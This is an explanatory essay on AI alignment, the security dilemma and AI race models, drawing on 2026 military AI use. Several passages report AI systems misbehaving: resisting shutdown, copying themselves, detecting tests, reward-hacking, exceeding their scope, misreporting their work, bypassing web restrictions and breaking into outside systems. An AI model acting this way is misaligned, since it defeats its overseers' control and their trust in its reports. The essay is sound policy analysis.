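# Why a rival's AI aligned to its own government offers adversaries no reassurance

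## What does it mean for a state's AI to be aligned, and why might that not comfort a rival?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Much of it is motivated by the worry that a capable system may accidentally learn the wrong aim in training and then act on it where nobody can correct it. Governments now share that worry because they are bringing AI into military and intelligence work. According to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Pentagon adopted a strategy in January 2026 that calls for an "AI-first" force, and the Chinese military has been looking to build Chinese language models into its command and intelligence systems.

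Each government wants AI that follows its orders, but it is less clear that it should want its rival's AI to do the same. An AI that reliably carries out its government's wishes is less likely to get out of control, but it is also a better tool for whatever that government wants to do to other countries. The stakes would be highest with superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so any claim about how states would react to a rival's superintelligence is a prediction with no past cases to support it.

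### Aligned with whom

The narrow definition of alignment comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2018 that an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property intent alignment, which concerns the AI's motives rather than its skill. Christiano compared the AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. Such an assistant may misread an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect and still count as aligned. Similarly, an AI that buys apples for an operator who prefers oranges is still aligned if it bought them because it believed the operator liked apples.

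This definition does not limit what the operator may want. An AI aligned with a moral code would refuse a cruel instruction, an AI bound by law would refuse an illegal one, and an AI that worked for humanity as a whole would weigh foreigners' interests against those of its operator's country. An intent-aligned AI does any of these things only if its operator wants it to.

People use "alignment" in different senses, which causes confusion. CNAS uses it narrowly to mean that an AI pursues its intended objectives, and notes that other writers also count whether the AI's effects on society are desirable and ethical. The Pentagon's AI office defines alignment as a measure of whether models represent "human preferences or values", but does not specify which humans.

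In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) separate the technical question of how to align an AI with given goals from the ethical question of which goals those should be. They argue that solving only the technical question can reduce the risk from misalignment while raising the risk of misuse. A misaligned AI strong enough to dominate humanity might do so for its own ends, whereas an aligned AI of the same strength would give that power to the people who direct it. They think alignment methods that don't increase the risk of misuse are possible in principle, but that many current techniques plausibly do increase it.

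Governments are unlikely to choose AI aligned with humanity's interests unprompted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) plausibly predicts that states and their leaders will demand AI that serves their own interests instead.

### A cyber-defence agent

Suppose a country's cyber command runs an AI agent to protect its power grid and army networks. The agent looks for intruders, shuts them out and repairs the flaws they used. Because it can work out how attackers get in, it could also break into other countries' networks, and its commanders may order it to.

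The cyber command is the agent's *principal*, meaning the person, office or organisation whose instructions the builders made the AI to follow. The agent is a *controllable AI* if the command can direct it, correct it and stop it. *Loss of control* means that the agent acts against the command's wishes and the command cannot stop it. Control and alignment usually go together, but an agent can have one without the other. An agent with aims of its own may stay controllable because it runs on an isolated machine with an off switch. The command may also be unable to recall an aligned agent that has copied itself across many networks in pursuit of hackers.

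CNAS describes how operators could permanently lose control of a model. If it copies itself to outside systems and runs there independently, they lose most of their means of changing it or shutting it down. National security agencies may face this problem first because they are the most likely to deploy models with the best offensive cyber skills. Researchers have already seen models try to copy themselves without permission and resist shutdown, although the misbehaviour has so far been worse in experiments than in ordinary use. A rival therefore has some evidence for fearing an accident. An agent might mistake a routine probe for an invasion, or keep attacking after its commanders have agreed to a ceasefire.

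CNAS points out that security work routinely calls for secrecy, deception and the use of force. An aligned agent in this setting therefore deceives and breaks rules only where its commanders authorise it. If the cyber command orders it to black out a rival's capital and it does so as instructed, the alignment has worked, whether or not the commanders were right to give the order.

An AI can be "safe" in two senses. It may be safe from accident, meaning it will not do what its principal never wanted, or safe for others, meaning people outside the principal's country have little to fear from it. A missile that never explodes in its silo is safe in the first sense but still threatens the city it is aimed at. Similarly, a government that announces it has made its military AI safe may mean only that it no longer expects accidents, and a foreign ministry that hears the announcement will still want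 to know whom the AI will be used against.

In the United States, companies build the most capable AI systems, so the principal may be a firm rather than the government. Rivals may not draw that distinction. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers who wrote about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, consistently treated the firm's abilities as an extension of American state power. This is evidence of what rivals actually believed, which much of the debate over superintelligence lacks.

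### Why a rival's gain in safety can alarm

International relations scholars have long studied how one state's precautions frighten another. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no authority above them must worry that the others will attack or dominate them. Each group gathers power to escape the power of the others, which makes the others less secure and drives them to prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats.

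In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that the steps a state takes to make itself safer often make others less safe. For example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size inevitably threatened any country with a coast to raid, trade to cut off or colonies to isolate. The Germans knew that Britain could threaten their colonies and trade in any quarrel, so the navy gave Britain coercive power over them whether or not Britain intended it to. Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether defence is easier than attack and whether defensive arms look different from offensive ones.

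He argued that the fear of being exploited drives it most strongly. A state that could survive a broken agreement or a surprise attack can wait to see what others do, but a state that could not will act at the first ambiguous sign. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb centred on whether the country could survive a Soviet lead. Opponents of a crash programme thought the margin of safety was wide enough, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain. A rival's superintelligence might remove that margin entirely if it is as powerful as forecasters suppose.

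The cyber-defence agent resembles the fleet, except that its obedience is in question. Nobody in Berlin doubted that British crews would obey the Admiralty, and confirmation that they did would hardly have reassured anyone there. An AI agent may not obey its government, and a rival has reason to fear it whether it does or not.

To calm such fears, a state must convince its rival that it will not attack or coerce it, which is called *reassurance*. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, describes this as signalling that the two states' goals are compatible. To be believable, in this account, the signal must be an act that a state with hostile goals would be unlikely to take because it would sacrifice too much by doing so. Scrapping its landing craft might qualify, but a speech about peaceful intentions would not. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed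 in a formal model that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

Alignment does badly by this standard. A government that plans to attack needs an obedient agent at least as much as one that plans only to defend itself. Both will pay for the research and run the same tests, so a rival who studies the results cannot tell one government from the other. Verifiable training records would be a partial exception. CNAS recommends work on cryptographic methods that would let outsiders verify how developers trained a model, in part so that the United States can give other countries credible assurances about its AI development. Such records might show, for instance, whether an agent had practised thousands of attacks on foreign power grids or none. That would be some evidence of the government's purpose because it would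 reveal the government's choices, which a test of whether the agent obeys orders would not.

Even a rival that believes the government is peaceful today has to think about later years, so it would want a *credible commitment*, a promise that others believe because breaking it would be impossible or too damaging to whoever made it. James Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), asked why rational states ever fight, given that under very broad conditions some settlement exists that both would prefer to a war. His two answers were that states have private information about their strength and resolve and reasons to misrepresent it, and that they may be unable to commit credibly to keeping the bargain. Evidence that a government's AI is aligned may correct a rival's estimate of the government's strength, but it does not bind the government to anything.

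Patell and Guest consider a United States that has acquired powerful AI and wants to promise not to use it to threaten other countries' survival. They identify two obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a country's behavior while other states constrain it may be a poor guide to its behavior once AI has freed it from those constraints. The second, the type shift problem, is that leaders change and so do their aims. Jervis had already observed that decision makers in general cannot bind their successors or even themselves. Aligning an AI with an office rather than with the person who holds it does not reduce the type shift problem, because the next minister inherits an equally obedient agent.

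Adversaries may doubt that AI can confer such power, that the United States is on course to get it, or that Washington would want to use it against them. If a rival has doubts like these, a government may need to reassure it only a little to keep it from launching a preventive attack.

### The thesis

These terms allow a short statement of the argument.

1. Intent alignment fixes whose will an AI serves, and sets no limit on what that will contains.
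2. A state's AI serves the will of that state's government.
3. Rival states fear that will.
4. Evidence of alignment shows that the AI will do what its government wants. It does not show what the government wants.
5. So evidence of alignment answers the rivals' fear of accident and leaves their fear of the government's intent.

A stronger version of the argument holds that alignment increases the fear of intent. This assumes that a government can do more with an AI it trusts. CNAS offers some support for that assumption. It expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on the use of models as they become more capable, because commanders who are confident in an agent can give it wider access and more authority. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to the stronger version. They argue that a state endangers every state if it loses control of a highly capable AI, and still poses "a direct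 threat to the survival of its peers" if it keeps control. They expect rivals to threaten sabotage in either case, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction.

Some of the argument's premises are more secure than others. Intent alignment by definition leaves open what the government wants, although a government could decide to build a different kind of AI, such as one that refuses unlawful orders. Saying that the AI serves "the government" is a simplification, since its principal might be a president, a general staff or a company, and these may want different things. Whether rivals fear what the government wants is an empirical question, and the answer must vary between pairs of states. Jervis thought the security dilemma was milder between states with compatible ideologies or a common culture. The claim that evidence of alignment doesn't reveal intent assumes that rivals can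 see and believe the evidence, and that the AI's design doesn't restrict what its principal can do with it. The stronger version of the argument also needs evidence that trust in an AI adds to a government's power.

A country still gains something when its rival's AI is aligned. Rendall and colleagues identify three separate dangers in a race for advanced AI: that a rival pulls ahead, that the race sets off a war, and that humans lose control of the AI. Loss of control could be a disaster for every country, whoever built the system, so a lower risk that a rival's AI will escape is good news for other governments too. How much it reassures them depends on how much of their fear was about loss of control.

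## Does making an AI obey its government make that government more powerful?

A government gets little from a powerful AI that it is afraid to use. A cyber command that suspects its agent of exceeding orders will keep it off live networks and have people check its work, leaving much of the agent's skill unused. The stronger version of the thesis assumes that commanders will use a better-aligned AI more widely and that their government will gain power as a result. Events in 2026 offer some evidence for both assumptions, but trust is only one of the limits on what a government can do with AI.

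### What misalignment costs an army

Armed forces are used to machines that fail, and CNAS cites the Patriot missile system as an example. In 1991 a timing error made a Patriot battery miss an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, and in 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Engineers can check that conventional software will behave as intended by tracing its logical rules, but they cannot do this with a neural network, which learns its behaviour from data and stores it in as many as trillions of numbers.

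CNAS considers misalignment a worse liability than ordinary unreliability because the usual remedies don't work. Making an unreliable targeting system more capable improves it, but if the system has learned to target the wrong things, added capability only makes it better at finding them. A misaligned system's mistakes are also more likely to accumulate. A mediocre logistics program wastes some supplies, whereas a misaligned one may work steadily toward the wrong objective and counteract attempts to correct it.

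Testing may not reveal the problem. In one experiment that CNAS describes, researchers trained an agent on obstacle courses where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. A military system trained to win engagements might similarly have learned nothing about avoiding escalation, and its commanders might find out only in a crisis. Newer models may also detect that they are being tested. In some misalignment evaluations, Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more.

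CNAS suspects that misalignment is more likely to surface in war, because combat is full of situations unlike those in training and the enemy tries to create more of them. It acknowledges that researchers have done little to test whether military settings change how models behave, so its conclusion that the decisive edge will go to whoever can deploy systems they can rely on is a forecast.

### How trust turns into power

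If the cyber command's engineers find a training method that makes the agent much less likely to exceed its orders, the command can do more with the agent even though its hacking skill is unchanged.

A government whose AI obeys it can start by lifting restrictions on that AI. CNAS points out that organisations generally limit the data an AI can read for intelligence analysis, deny planning systems the authority to carry out decisions, and run cyber systems in sandboxes, which are computing environments sealed off from outside networks. An intelligence system is more useful if it can read more data, and a cyber agent works best with direct access to the internet.

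The command can also leave a more reliable agent alone for longer. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of overstepping at each step of an operation has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without overstepping. If engineers cut the risk per step to 0.1 per cent, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. A gain in reliability that looks modest can therefore allow an agent that needed constant watching to run an operation overnight. The calculation assumes that missteps are independent, so it fits a careless agent better than one with aims of its own.

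Supervision takes people and computing power. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 targets in a day and a person needs half an hour to check each one. Checking them all takes 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. If commanders trust the system enough to check one target in ten, they need only six or seven shifts. AI can do some of the supervision, but that takes computing power. OpenAI says it uses a substantial amount to monitor its models for misalignment, including those it uses internally. A government whose agents needed less supervision could run more of them with the same computing power.

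Some of the people who do the work might also refuse. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts that Google withdrew in 2018 from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to bring AI to the armed forces, after its employees protested. An agent that tries to do whatever its principal wants would not protest, and if AI let 20 people run an operation that would otherwise need 2,000, fewer people could leak it. A government would gain most from this if it were planning something its own officials would object to, and obedient AI might make coups easier for the same reason.

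A government that doubts its staff's loyalty may gain little by replacing them with AI whose loyalty it also doubts. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that AI models will pose the same insider risks as human personnel, who can use their authorised access to do harm, and that programmes for detecting such insiders have not yet adapted. CNAS mentions inappropriate whistleblowing and secretly hoarding login credentials as possible examples.

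A reliable AI may also make threats more believable. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in the 1960s that a threat works only if its target expects to be spared for complying. If a government threatens to cut power to a rival's capital unless the rival withdraws its troops, the rival must believe that the government's AI will attack on command and will otherwise hold back. The rival may doubt the threat if the AI might refuse the order, and has less reason to withdraw if the AI might attack anyway.

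Reliability does not help with every threat. Schelling also argued that states can coerce each other by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither fully controls, and an agent that its own government might fail to restrain could create such a risk. A government may also struggle to prove that it has a cyber weapon, since a rival that sees a demonstration can repair the flaws it exploited. The case that alignment adds to coercive power is therefore mostly theoretical, whereas there is already evidence from companies and armies of how trust affects what people delegate to AI.

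### Alignment training as a capability gain

The cyber command example assumed the agent's skill stayed the same, but alignment methods can also make an AI more useful. The Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024), an advocacy piece, compares a misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on the launch pad and calls AI safety "a required element of geopolitical power".

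The best historical example is instruction-following training. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had learned to predict the next word of a text, so it might answer a question with a list of similar questions. OpenAI then had people write good answers and rank the model's attempts, and trained it toward the answers they preferred. In 2022 its researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, although the new model was less than a hundredth of the size. The researchers had set out to align the model with what its users wanted, and doing so made it a much better product.

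The training arguably taught the model little and mostly brought out abilities it already had, and it even lowered scores on some standard tests. These limits matter less to a government than they might to a scientist, because an ability adds to a state's power only if someone can use it.

Training can improve capability and damage alignment at the same time, which is a bigger problem for the argument. According to CNAS, a growing share of progress since late 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. If the model can earn a reward by cheating, training reinforces the cheating. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were significant improvements on earlier models but were also especially prone to cheating in this way, though both companies later released more capable models that misbehaved less. So neither a government nor its rivals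 can assume that the most capable AI available to that government will also be the most obedient.

### Developers hold back models they cannot trust

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex that October because it could not trust the model enough. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), the model tended in tests to do more than users had asked and to misreport its own work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users.

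These faults were more serious because the model's main selling point was its ability to handle tasks without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that it was expected to be much better at this than OpenAI's previous model. A user who cannot trust an agent to stay within its task, or to describe honestly what it did, has to supervise it closely and so loses much of that advantage.

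Anthropic restricted its models' web access after similar trouble. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This precaution applied to testing and did not remove web access for Claude's customers, but a developer that tests its agents offline learns less about how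 they will behave online.

Misbehaviour also interrupted the development of new models. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and held back some larger runs for longer. According to a July commentary from CNAS (2026), the available evidence suggests that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until about a week later. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes a similar pause at Anthropic, which also halted external cyber evaluations of unreleased models.

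These decisions are direct evidence that distrust keeps capable AI out of use. But the pauses in training were temporary. OpenAI restarted the large run it had paused on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Both companies also have customers and a reputation to protect, and a general who expects to lose a battle may accept an agent that a software company would hold back.

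### Maven and the war in Iran

The Pentagon accepted in its January 2026 strategy, which CNAS quotes, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security professionals, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership.

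The United States put this policy into practice in its air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces chose targets with the help of Maven Smart System, software that grew out of Project Maven and that Palantir now runs with the Pentagon. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, the software combines intelligence feeds on a single map, and the American command for the Middle East was drawing on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets, and analysts check the labels. An algorithm then proposes weapons, and the user can compare them by time, distance and fuel before ordering the strike from the same screen. Claude has supplied the system's language-model features, such as querying the data in plain language.

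CSIS credits Maven with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven performed as well as an Iraq War cell with more than 2,000 staff. If that result carries over from exercises to war, it is strong evidence that AI can make an army more powerful. The claim that language models speed up targeting another fivefold comes from a single anonymous official.

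Accounts differ on how much of the targeting in Iran the AI did. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software produced hundreds of strike coordinates. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) states that it is unclear exactly how, and to what extent, the military is using Maven and other AI tools there.

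The causes of the war's most notorious error, a strike on a primary school in the city of Minab, are also in dispute. The strike came on the first day and killed more than 170 people, most of them students, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. American officials told The New York Times that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. The U.S. military had earlier classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to Los Angeles Times reporting cited by The Decoder. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence, and Air Force Times asks whether a person checked them before the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at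 fault.

The war weakens the claim that a government must align its AI before it can gain much military power from it. American forces appear to have gained a great deal from AI that nobody considers fully reliable, because people were supposed to catch its errors. Better alignment would add to that power mainly by letting commanders drop checks they still consider necessary. But Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that some experts already see human oversight becoming a formality. If they are right, commanders are delegating before they have good reason to trust the system, and better alignment would do more to reduce mistakes than to increase delegation.

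### Where obedience stops helping

An obedient AI can still work from bad data. If the accounts of Minab are right, an AI trying its hardest to hit the naval facility its commanders intended would have hit the school. A careful agent might have asked how old the record was, but it could not have read a note in a system it had no access to. Better access to data may also account for much of what Maven has achieved. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said staff spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it before they had such software. An army can gain a lot by connecting its databases without making any AI more loyal.

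Supplies also limit how many targets an army can strike. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days, according to a White House count cited by the Arms Control Association. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's pace. The slowdown may have several causes, including a shrinking list of targets worth hitting. But no army can keep striking faster than it can replace its missiles and maintain its aircraft, and even a perfectly obedient targeting system doesn't help it do either.

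Some of the obstacles are within the government itself. Maven is part of a larger Pentagon plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the services. In a 2025 report cited by CSIS, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that the Pentagon still lacked a framework for guiding that plan. It also criticised duplicated work and restrictive data rules. If an office isn't allowed to share its files with an AI agent, the agent would be of limited use there, even if it were trustworthy.

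A government may also depend on a company that has its own views on what the AI should do. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" of Claude, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which requires Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from the products they use in Pentagon work. Anthropic is fighting the label in court. According to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), the department believes it needs the most capable models without guardrails to stay ahead of competitors. It may regard even a model that consistently follows its developer's rules as an unreliable tool.

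The enemy can also interfere, because language models are vulnerable to hacking and manipulation, as CNAS (2026) notes in Foreign Policy. An agent that faithfully follows orders becomes dangerous to its own commander if an enemy can forge them, and decoys can mislead an aligned agent as easily as any other. Alignment research offers some protection, since many tools for detecting misalignment also help detect tampering. The enemy can build the same kind of system, too. Chatham House reports that both sides in Ukraine use AI to process data and select targets. Because military power is relative, an alignment method that spreads to both sides may make their armies more effective without giving either an advantage.

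Finally, most of this wartime evidence concerns tools, but the thesis is about agents. A tool is reliable if it does a narrow job, such as marking vehicles in a satellite picture, correctly each time. An aligned agent has to pursue its principal's aims in situations that no instruction covers, and a good record of marking vehicles is little evidence that an AI would do that. CNAS expects AI to be most valuable in long autonomous operations, sophisticated cyber operations, strategic planning and AI research, where people cannot check every step. Maven has mainly sped up decisions that people were still supposed to make. A foreign government that studied the Iran war would have learned that American forces can find and strike targets very quickly, but not whether Washington would trust an AI to run a campaign by itself.

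## When does a rival's controllable AI make the security dilemma worse?

Jervis argued that two conditions ease the security dilemma. If defence is easier than attack, a state can make itself much safer while making its neighbours only slightly less safe. If defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, a state can buy only those and alarm nobody. He thought the most dangerous world was one where attack is easier and the weapons look alike, because even a peaceful state then has to arm as an aggressor would. An obedient general-purpose AI is very hard to label as offensive or defensive, and experts disagree about whether it will favour attack or defence.

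### The same model for attack and defence

The cyber command's agent repairs software flaws at home that probably also exist abroad, where it could exploit them. Its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, are the same whether it is repairing flaws or exploiting them. A foreign inspector who studied the weights might learn what the agent could do, but not what the command will use it for, because that depends on an instruction the command can rewrite in a minute.

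Older weapons usually gave more warning than an AI would. A country that wanted to turn a line of fortresses into an invasion force had to build vehicles and train crews, and its neighbours could watch. Jervis valued inspection partly because it warns of coming dangers, even though it can't guarantee that a state will stay peaceful. Inspecting an AI would give much less warning, and better control reduces it further. Commanders have to retrain an agent that resists orders to attack, which takes time and may leave traces, but they can skip that step if the agent does whatever they ask. A rival might still notice the agent probing its networks, since an attack on a power grid takes preparation as well as an order.

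In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays published by RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe. AI, by contrast, is used throughout the civilian economy and the armed forces, often in functionally identical forms, so inspectors checking one use would see secrets about many others. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. This would help with the labelling problem if members could also stop one another from giving military orders to an unmarked civilian model.

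The balance between attack and defence is harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues survey fears that AI could help states design biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile launchers that a nuclear power relies on to retaliate. In his essay for the RAND collection, Fearon doubts that AI will end nuclear deterrence. He argues that defenders could use decoys, move their weapons at random and keep systems off networks, while an attacker could never test a disarming strike in advance. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe model cyber conflict and find that more investment may favour attackers at first and defenders later.

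Jervis regarded a secure ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons as equivalent to a strong defence, since neither side can profit from attacking. If Fearon is right, China and the United States would keep that protection even against a rival with an obedient superintelligence, and the security dilemma between them would be milder than the thesis suggests. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues collection, points out that fear of a disarming strike could prompt a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

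### Security seekers and expansionists

A security dilemma in the strict sense arises between states that mainly want to keep what they have. If the government with the obedient AI plans to conquer its neighbours, they are right to be afraid, and reassuring them would only mislead them. If the rival wants to expand, it may object to the AI because the AI would stop it, and its alarm is no reason to regret having the AI. But when both governments want only security, better alignment can do harm that neither intends, because it gives one a more reliable tool that the other cannot safely ignore.

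Governments often misjudge which case they are in. Jervis quotes Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, who told the Senate in 1949 that any country that felt threatened by the North Atlantic Treaty should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth." An official who reasons this way will take a rival's fear as proof of its aggression. Jervis also saw the opposite danger. In the 1930s British leaders treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances, a policy that would have suited a Germany that wanted only security.

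A government's own supporters can also make its aims look expansionist. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and spoken of an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. They support the aim of defending liberal democracy, but argue that Chinese and Russian leaders who read such statements have clear reason to worry about their own security, and would worry more if they expected the AI to work as promised.

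### A two-player race

Fear of a rival's AI also affects how carefully a state builds its own. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

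A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose state A leads state B by 0.3 in capability, both know it, and enmity is 0.6, so B values A's success at 0.4. If A takes every precaution, B can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7, for an expected payoff of nearly 0.7 rather than the 0.4 it would get by letting A win. So B cuts its safety, A has to do the same to stay ahead, and both keep going until A's safety is down to 0.5. To overtake A now, B would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2, for a payoff of slightly less than 0.2. Letting A win is worth 0.2, because A has a 50 per cent chance of success, so B has no reason to cut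 further. A wins the race with a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity in the example rises to 1, A's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.3, A can take every precaution.

Enmity is the part of the model most relevant to the thesis because it measures the harm a state expects if a rival's AI works as intended. An AI built to serve both countries would lower enmity by making a rival's victory less harmful, but one that served only a hostile government would leave it high, however well it was engineered. Armstrong and colleagues recommend lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They leave out states so hostile that they would prefer a disaster to the other's victory, and the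 race between such states would be worse.

Armstrong and colleagues find that transparency can make disaster more likely. For two teams at an enmity of 1, with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster if nobody knows how capable anyone is and 67 per cent if everybody knows. Close competitors who can see each other have more reason to cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable, because states are most likely to miscalculate when they are unsure what their rivals can do. Openness might therefore reduce the risk of war through misunderstanding, which concerns Kreps, while increasing the risk of laboratory accidents, which concerns Armstrong and colleagues.

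### What happens when safety gets cheaper

Better alignment methods may let developers make an AI safe with less delay. In Armstrong and colleagues' model this helps, because teams skimp less on safety when they gain less by skimping. In the example, halving the speed lost for each unit of safety has the same effect as doubling A's lead.

| Enmity | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster if safety costs half as much |
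|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 70% | 40% |

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reached a less reassuring result with a model in which two states choose when to deploy a technology and which version to use. The states learn more about the technology over time. At any point, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but carries a greater risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states.

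Making the powerful version safer lowers the chance that each deployment goes wrong, but it can also tempt states to deploy a version they would otherwise have left alone. In one numerical example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent, both states can hold back while one leads, and use only a weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. A safety breakthrough that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely.

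When enmity is higher, states are already willing to deploy dangerous AI systems, so making those systems safer is more likely to reduce the overall risk. This partly counts against the thesis. Between bitter rivals, better control may do little to reduce the fear of deliberate attack, but it is more likely to prevent accidents than it is between states on better terms. Lowering enmity never increases the risk of disaster in this model.

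Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a related model of competition between AI developers, compares developers' temptation to take more risk when AI becomes safer to the way people take more chances when they wear seat belts or bicycle helmets. The added risk usually offsets only part of the safety benefit, but under competition it can offset all of it. If developers are already working at the limit of what they can build, they cannot easily turn extra safety into performance, so the improvement does reduce risk. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would increase total risk in practice.

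Suppose a government discovers a cheaper way to align its agents and uses the savings to build more powerful ones, so that the chance of an accident stays the same. Its rival is no safer from accidents and now faces a stronger AI that obeys that government. Even a partial offset matters, because the rival still faces the stronger AI. Paying developers to be careful may not prevent this. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably make a race safer when their competitors are almost as safety-conscious as they are.

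Other researchers disagree about whether the size of the danger affects racing. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, so the danger does not affect each competitor's decision about whether to wait. If that is right, reducing the danger would not speed up the race. But in a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, as summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), firms race perpetually when the risk is low and cannot keep racing when it is high. In that case, making safety easier to achieve could lower the risk enough to prolong a race that would otherwise have ended.

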